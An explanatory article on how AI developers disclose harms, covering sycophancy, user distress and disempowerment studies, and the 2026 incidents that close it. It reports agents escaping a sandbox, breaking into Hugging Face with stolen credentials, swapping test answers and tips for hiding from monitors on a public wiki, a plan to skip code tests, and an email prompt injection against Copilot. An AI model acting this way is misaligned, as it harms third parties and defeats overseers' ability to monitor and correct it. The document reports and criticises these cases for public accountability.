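# Public disclosure of side effects and harms by AI developers

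## What counts as a side effect, a harm and a disclosure

AI developers, the companies and laboratories that build AI systems, learn things about those systems that users do not know, including some of the damage they do. For example, a chatbot may make a distressed user worse, or a change to a search engine may leave a newspaper's website with few visitors. Public disclosure means publishing what the developer knows about such effects where anyone can read it. Telling only a regulator or other developers is confidential reporting. Developers mostly decide for themselves which of the two to do. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues point out in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) that the law rarely requires those who provide or deploy AI systems to disclose the risks.

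### Side effects, narrow and wide

Researchers in machine learning use "side effect" for damage a system does to something its objective leaves out. The objective is the formula that defines success during training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The objective does not include the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or dent walls, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage in advance. Side effects will probably be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, and an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

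A system can cause side effects even when it does its job. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but then soaks them by driving through a puddle at full speed. If the goal is a short journey, that is the best way to drive. Oregon State University's public repository, *Negative Side Effects*, collects cases from products on the market, including a robot vacuum that finishes its cleaning cycle but chips the paint off the bottoms of the doors. Side effects that don't interfere with the task are hard to spot at the design stage, and many are discovered only after release. The makers of the Roomba vacuum learned only after people in Asia were using it that it could lock onto the hair of a person lying on the floor. A company can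 therefore test in good faith and still first learn of a side effect from its customers.

The debate over disclosure needs a wider sense of "side effect" that covers any unintended consequence of building or using an AI system, including effects on users' health, beliefs and skills, on work, on the environment, and on people who never used the system. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. The outlets were not Google's users in any ordinary sense. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties a negative externality. Amodei and colleagues say that externalities are what designers really want to avoid, since there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

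Misalignment is a separate idea, referring to model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. Misaligned systems are more likely to produce side effects, but Saisubramanian and colleagues warn against inferring misalignment from side effects. For example, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move. The cars were following a sensible instruction not to hit obstacles, and lacked only the knowledge that edging forward startles a bird.

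### Harms and incidents

A harm is damage to a person, group, organisation, society or the environment to which an AI system contributed, even if there were other causes. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell their editors to rule out a case if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Passing this test does not establish that the developer broke the law or that the product had a defect. The harm may also be intentional, as when a swindler clones a voice using a tool whose maker intended no damage. Some harms are easier to measure than others. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contrasts financial loss, which comes with a figure, with damage to someone's reputation or mental health.

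People disagree more about "incident". The OECD defines it as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only plausible, the OECD calls it a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such cases, also counts near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. For disclosure by developers, it helps to define an incident slightly more broadly, as a specific event or episode in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. This would include a case where an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser) gets out of its test environment but causes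 no harm.

### What a developer may know

A developer may know about individual incidents, and it may also have measured how common a harm is. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 850 million by December 2025, and 0.15% of that is well over a million people. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the figure is not a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Measuring that harm also requires knowing how the model answered, and OpenAI's October update included rates of undesired answers.

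An incident is a single event with a date and a victim. An entry on the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, concerns an Australian patient whose doctor used an AI tool to transcribe an appointment. The tool reportedly added a false claim about taking psychedelic mushrooms to the patient's medical record. The entry doesn't show how common such errors are.

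A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually do not count it as a near miss, because the safeguard worked as designed. A developer might well want to log both kinds of event.

Finally, a developer may know of a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone. Wei and Heim call this a flaw or a hazard, and the AI Incident Database's category for it is "issue". Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, hid instructions in an email that got the assistant to reveal sensitive information without its user noticing. Weaknesses like this are the most awkward to publish, because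 describing an unrepaired flaw also shows people how to exploit it.

### The channels and their readers

| Channel | What it usually carries | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Measurements and experiments, with methods | Anyone |
| System card, which accompanies a new model | Tests, known risks and safeguards at release | Anyone |
| Published incident report | One episode, its causes and the repair | Anyone |
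| Usage or transparency report | Periodic counts, such as banned accounts | Anyone |
| Securities filing | Risks that matter to investors | Anyone |
| Report to a regulator | Events that meet a legal definition | The authority that receives it |
| Exchange between developers | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | The companies in the agreement |

Public documents can be hard to interpret. Transparency reports, for example, may give the number of accounts a company bans or child-safety reports it files. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that these numbers depend on how much the company spends on detection, so readers cannot tell whether a rise reflects more abuse or better detection.

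Securities filings follow a different standard, called financial materiality. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Under a rival standard, impact materiality, they would also disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. The difference matters in practice. Allmendinger and colleagues found no risk like the Turkish outlets' in Alphabet's filings, before or after the traffic fell.

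Reports to regulators mostly do not reach the public. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports of serious incidents with general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk go to the EU AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act does not require either body to publish the reports, and its definition of "serious incident" leaves out many harms that are serious in the common-sense meaning of the word. California's law and New York's, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires that the public be told.

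Some developers have also agreed to share safety information with one another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Users' emotional dependence on a chatbot does not obviously fit any of these categories. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes this voluntary exchange from incident reporting, which it defines as a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event, and recommends the voluntary channel for near misses.

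Channels differ in purpose as well as readership. Wei and Heim distinguish systems meant to help others learn to avoid the same accident from systems meant to hold whoever was responsible accountable. Few systems do both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report voluntarily.

### Why the developer often knows first

Much of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. Ezell and colleagues argue that, to work out why an agent did something harmful, an investigator needs the user's prompts, the log of the agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Public databases usually have none of these. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. People outside the company know about it only because researchers reported it. Complaints also go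 to the company first and may never reach a journalist. Before a model is released, only the developer and people it invites can study it.

The developer is not always the first to notice a problem. The patient may well have spotted the false drug claim before the maker of the transcription tool did, and a firm that sells its model to other firms may never see what their customers see. Even a developer that has the data may not understand it. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

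Outsiders who track AI harms rely mostly on the news. Volunteers send articles, and some court filings and social media posts, to the AI Incident Database, where human editors sort them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents there in 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the other large collection, which is automated. A commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events, and language models pick out the incidents and hazards among those that concern AI. At the time of the same count, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of these are duplicates, because an article that appears more than four days after an event can become a new entry. The OECD says the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens.

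For a harm to reach either collection, somebody has to notice it, recognise that an AI system was involved, keep a record and get that record to someone who will report it. The database then has to find the report and judge it to be within scope. Cases drop out at every step, some kinds more often than others. A fatal crash of a self-driving car will be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press probably won't be. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about dependency and subtle persuasion, which build up slowly and rarely produce a reportable event.

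Some harms do not fit the format of an incident report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped the authorities to accuse families wrongly of fraud. The scandal has no clear start or end, and the database's editors could enter it as one incident or as one per family. They have similar trouble with a translation program that makes the same error for thousands of people, and with damage that shows only across a whole population. Developers have many test failures that had no consequences outside the test, and many aggregate claims that nobody can trace to identifiable events, but the database's current guide normally excludes both.

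Self-harm illustrates the gap between reported cases and estimated ones. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found six cases in the first and three in the second. By extrapolating OpenAI's published rates to all chatbots in the United States, they estimated about 4 million such conversations that year, up from 2.4 million in 2024. This extrapolation is a large assumption, and they claim only medium confidence in the result. They also estimated that conversations in which users sought support related to self-harm had roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly had fallen by nearly half. Someone who had only the news reports, without the rates OpenAI chose to publish, would have seen the cases multiply and concluded that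 chatbots were getting more dangerous per conversation.

### Three views

People disagree about who should see what an AI developer knows about the harms of its systems. Some hold that developers should publish harms by default and justify whatever they withhold. Others would have developers share the information in confidence with governments and other developers, who can act on it without alarming the public or instructing attackers. Still others would let the company choose what to publish and for whom. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If publication does little to reduce harm, the argument for doing it by default is much weaker, although people who were hurt may still have a claim to know. Compulsion adds little if companies already publish unflattering findings voluntarily, but leaving the choice to them looks much worse if they publish mainly what suits them. If fear of lawsuits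 and investigations leads companies to stop looking for harms or recording them, a duty to publish could leave the public knowing less than before, and a confidential channel with some legal protection would be more useful.

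## What developers have published about effects on users and society

Between April 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several accounts of harm, or possible harm, that their AI systems do to users. These accounts illustrate what voluntary public disclosure can look like and what readers need to use it.

A useful account defines the harm precisely enough that an outsider could recognise a case. It explains how the company measured the harm and gives the total that the cases are a share of, such as weekly users or conversations. It also gives the measurement's error rate, because a rare harm is easy to overcount. Finally, it covers who is most affected, what the company changed, and what the company still doesn't know.

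### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour OpenAI called sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

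OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback and gave few details. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the sycophancy arose. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, several "reward signals" score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial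 alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI also explained why nobody stopped the launch. The automated tests of behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, which it called the wrong decision. This is probably the most useful fact in the account, and an embarrassing one that no outsider could have worked out. Other developers can learn from it not to dismiss their own testers' concerns because users like a model.

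OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not publish the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update, or how many people received them or were harmed by them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and without these figures readers can't tell whether the update harmed a handful of them or many thousands.

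### OpenAI's estimates of distress among users

Six months later OpenAI published figures on a related subject. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the estimate of possible suicidal planning among weekly users, and it also covers psychosis, mania and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI gave percentages but not the total number of users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* took that total from a statement earlier that month by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The last column below uses the same total.

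| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, if there are 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The figures cover a single week. The number of people affected over a year would be not much higher than the weekly number if the same people show these signs every week, but it could be many times higher if they are mostly different people.

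OpenAI also reported on an update to GPT-5, released on 3 October, that more than 170 clinicians helped it prepare. It estimated that, in ordinary use, answers that fell short of its own standards became 65% less common in conversations about both suicide and severe mental illness, and about 80% less common where the user showed emotional reliance. These are relative falls, and OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 65% fall could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and with this many users, the difference amounts to a large number of conversations.

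OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows the mental health score rising from 0.273 for the old model to 0.926 for the new one, and the emotional reliance score rising from 0.507 to 0.976. A score of 1 would mean that no answer broke the rules. The old model scored low partly because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. The addendum also includes results that got worse, such as the rate of made-up answers on a factual quiz, which rose from 49% to 52%.

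Clinicians also compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model, depending on the topic. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the definition of an undesirable answer is fairly loose.

### Why a rare harm needs an error rate

OpenAI says in a footnote that its system raises some false alarms, which is unavoidable if it is to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But OpenAI published no error rate with its estimates, which depend heavily on that rate.

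Suppose that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that the classifier, the program that sorts the conversations, flags all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 798.8 million users. That error rate is purely illustrative, and most people would call a test that accurate excellent. Even so, about 800,000 of the 2 million people flagged, or 40%, would be flagged wrongly.

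If 0.15% is the share of users whom the classifier flagged, rather than the share who are true cases, the same error rate would make about 800,000 of the 1.2 million flags false, leaving 400,000 true cases. Missed cases would instead make the reported figure too low. A classifier that never raised a false alarm but found only half of the true cases would flag 1.2 million people when the actual number was 2.4 million. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, since it calls its figures estimates, but readers cannot check whether it did.

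Readers therefore need to know the classifier's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and its recall (the share of true cases it finds). The company should also explain how it calculated these, including how many conversations people checked by hand, and say whether the published figure is a raw count or a corrected one. It can disclose all of this without exposing any user's conversation.

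Later figures should come with the same information, because OpenAI warned that its definitions and tools would keep changing and that future measurements might not be directly comparable to past ones. It also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests of new models. Those tests can show whether a new model handles difficult prompts better, but not how many people are in trouble.

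OpenAI's next study of real conversations, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), used AI models to read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and look for something ChatGPT had done to cause it. In one case, the user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows without warning. In another, it kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The paper gives no overall rate of breaches, so readers can't tell whether they occurred in one of these conversations in ten or one in ten thousand. More capable models were better at finding the faults, so a company that upgrades the models it uses to review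 conversations may count more misbehaviour even if its chatbot has not changed.

### Users who hand their judgement to Claude

Anthropic was more open about its methods in its best-known study of harm to users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment". They define this as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered under this definition.

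A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation in which Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. In the worst groups of conversations, Claude answered stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges and told the user when to send them.

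Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall average therefore greatly understates the risk in conversations about relationships.

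The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values, often sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these shares are probably too low, because people who regret something later seldom come back to tell the chatbot. Most of those who had adopted a false belief showed no regret.

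The study reports that its classifier gave the same rating as a human in about 74% of test cases and came within one level in more than 95%. The second measure is generous, because the scale has only four levels and a mild case labelled moderate counts as a success. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. None of these numbers gives the share of "severe" labels that are wrong, and at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a small number of false alarms could make up much of the total. The confidence intervals are narrow (0.045% to 0.052% for false beliefs, for example), but they account only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

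Older conversations were available only where users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a sample of more than 500,000 of these, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Claude may have changed, people may have grown more willing to confide in it, or a different group of people may have started giving feedback.

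The same sample from Anthropic's study helps explain OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o. Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average where users had acted and regretted it, but stayed high where they had come to believe something false. Training on thumbs-up clicks is therefore likely to reward some harmful behaviour, as OpenAI had already learned from a failed launch.

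Anthropic's account is weakest on what the company changed. It suggested remedies, such as safeguards that follow a user over time and better education for users, but announced no specific change to Claude with the study. The researchers did publish their definitions and classifier prompts, so other developers could run the same analysis. Unless OpenAI does so, its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI reports the share of people affected in a week and Anthropic reports the share of conversations. A person who has fifty conversations in a week could run into a problem in any of them. The version of *Who's in Charge?* presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers the same 1.5 million conversations, so it doesn't add a later measurement.

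### Engineers who learn less with AI

Anthropic's other study from January 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), was an experiment, so it is better evidence of cause and effect. It tested whether programmers learn less when an AI assistant helps them. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used Python but did not know Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had to build two features with Trio and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

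Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports an average score of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's post describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", and others have repeated that number, but the gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the score about 25% lower.

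Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the engineers used the assistant. Those who had it write or debug their code averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. But these groups had between two and seven members each, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so the better learners may just have been more curious. Anthropic also notes that the quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The assistant in the study answered questions in a sidebar, and Anthropic expects a larger effect with agents that do the whole job, which is how many programmers now work.

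Later research mostly supports the warning, with one clear exception. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's work while they had it but worsened their performance once they had to work without it, especially if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 participants in a supervised test. Access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among those who had asked for explanations. It seems fairly safe to say that people who let AI do the work learn less from it, but Anthropic's study does not show that AI makes people learn less in general.

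Outsiders could have run this experiment, and some have run similar ones, but OpenAI's estimates and Anthropic's analysis of conversations required the companies' own data. These findings also carry the most risk for the companies, since a plaintiff's lawyer can quote them.

### The record across the industry

Most developers have published much less. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups, examined 13 of them for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The 13 include Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The reviewers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). They tracked progress on four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting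 incidents and policy violations, and sharing feedback from users.

Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but that people outside the companies don't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading companies had made moderate progress on reporting incidents since 2025, and the rest had made only limited progress. Companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Several have warned of risks to entry-level workers, but none has published research on the abuse of workers in its own labour supply. Partnership on AI notes that companies increasingly disclose information privately under new laws and voluntary commitments.

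Developers published usage data before data on harms. A company that hosts its own chatbot can count topics and users automatically, and the results are good advertising. Counting harms requires a definition of harm, a classifier to detect it, and a willingness to have the resulting number reported in the news.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the index had added new indicators. How people use the models after release and what effects the models have were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

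Environmental reporting varies by developer. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all publish their greenhouse gas emissions, which are rising steeply as they build data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had published none by August 2026, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). Anonymous sources told the New York Times that OpenAI had dropped or sidelined research on AI's environmental impact (Saunders, *AI Politics 13*). Some figures exist for individual models. For example, the French developer Mistral put the water consumption of its Mistral Large 2 at 281,000 cubic metres over 18 months.

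Even the companies that report emissions use different methods, and there is no agreed way to attribute emissions to a particular model. A company-wide total doesn't show how much of the increase comes from AI, and a figure for training one model leaves out everything others build on it. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) proposes a standard format for reporting carbon emissions and water use, with public dashboards that add up the footprint of an open model and all the models derived from it. Researchers estimating a closed model's footprint have to measure an open model and assume the two are similar.

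California's law SB253 was due to require companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to publicly report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, starting in November 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies. Raimonde and Maxwell point out that the two developers could classify the resulting emissions as part of their supply chain, which the law does not cover until 2027, and so delay reporting most of their emissions for another year.

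## How OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents caused by their models

OpenAI's estimates of distress and Anthropic's rates of disempowerment cover very large numbers of conversations. Since July 2026 both companies have also published accounts of individual incidents in which their models did things to other people's websites and computer systems. Most of these happened while the models were working as agents in training runs or tests, so there was no customer to notice and complain. The accounts include dates, so readers can work out how long each company took to notice an incident, tell those affected and tell the public.

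### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data.

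Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and on 16 July it announced a security incident. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and the next day the staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

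OpenAI called these findings preliminary and amended them a week later. It had described the more capable of the models as "pre-release", but now said this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also reported that the agents had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services during the attack, and had entered a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI published before it had the full story so that people who defend computer systems could understand what models can now do. That is a good reason, and the corrections did not undermine the main points.

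OpenAI published the problem within a day of recognising it, which is fast, but it could not easily have stayed silent. Hugging Face had already gone public. According to OpenAI's later technical report, Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI acts when nobody else knows about an incident.

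The technical report reveals more about what happened before the breach. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to the cyber test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

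OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. It is hard to say when OpenAI "knew", because its official date of detection is 19 July but some employees had seen important parts of the problem nearly two months earlier. A rule that sets a deadline based on when a company becomes aware of an incident would have to specify whose awareness counts.

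### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI also brought in three outside researchers, on terms it set, to examine what its models had done. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and that the researchers had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. METR (2026) gave preliminary answers to seven agreed questions and noted that OpenAI had redacted some numbers to protect its intellectual property.

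Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared the task to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal saw a conflict of interest, because METR depends entirely on OpenAI for access and has to consider how much scrutiny it can apply without losing that access.

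The reviewers reconstructed how the agents worked together and in what order they acted, which outsiders could not have done from public evidence. But they reviewed only one week, so they could not detect similar events that had happened in other weeks on a website anyone could read.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, which anyone can edit. On 4 September 2026 a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been using it as a message board. Reuters broke the story. The agents started posting there on 24 May, according to Willison. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names that the agents had made up. About half of the account names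 referred to OpenAI. The agents swapped test answers and advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, the agents looked for ways to carry on.

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The researchers also suspected that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down, because the posting stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses tied to OpenAI looked at the wiki. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits what the employees said. If the six weeks of posting began on 24 May, it ended in early July, and someone at OpenAI may have known about it before the company announced the Hugging Face breach.

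OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. In a statement on X, it did not say what it had known or when. It said it had stayed silent because it regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and because the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. OpenAI also denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees. According to Nolan, the employees had complained about executives, so this denial does not fully answer them.

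The argument about similarity has some merit. OpenAI had already described agents that left each other messages on an internal service and used them to cheat, so the wiki incident added less to public knowledge of how the models behave than the headlines implied. But OpenAI didn't own the wiki, so the moderators were cleaning up after someone else's test.

OpenAI's dealings with Congress make the argument harder to accept. Representative Pat Ryan says that he and Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that OpenAI refused to answer. If the wiki was similar enough to need no disclosure of its own, it was presumably the kind of case the representatives were asking about.

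AI developers have no standard for disclosing these incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, pointed out that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover them. He wanted legislators to extend those laws because voluntary disclosure has its limits. In computer security, by contrast, the established practice is to warn the owner of the affected system, fix the flaw, and then publish. OpenAI followed this practice with Hugging Face, with help from outside lawyers and a security firm, and briefed its executives regularly. According to its technical report, OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to "alignment incidents" in training and testing.

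How OpenAI disclosed an episode depended largely on whether it treated the episode as a security incident or as misalignment. The two overlap, and OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as misaligned behaviour. Unlike the episodes treated only as misalignment, the breach involved agents breaking into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face noticed and said so publicly.

OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. If OpenAI filed before Reuters published, a regulator knew about the wiki while the public and the US Congress did not. A report filed afterwards would be little evidence of OpenAI's willingness to disclose incidents. Alex Bores, a member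 of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found agents' posts on 12 sites besides the wiki, some from before the period covered by the original report and some from after it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites. The developer can check its own logs, but outsiders have to rely on what the agents wrote, including the names they gave themselves, which may be false.

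### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

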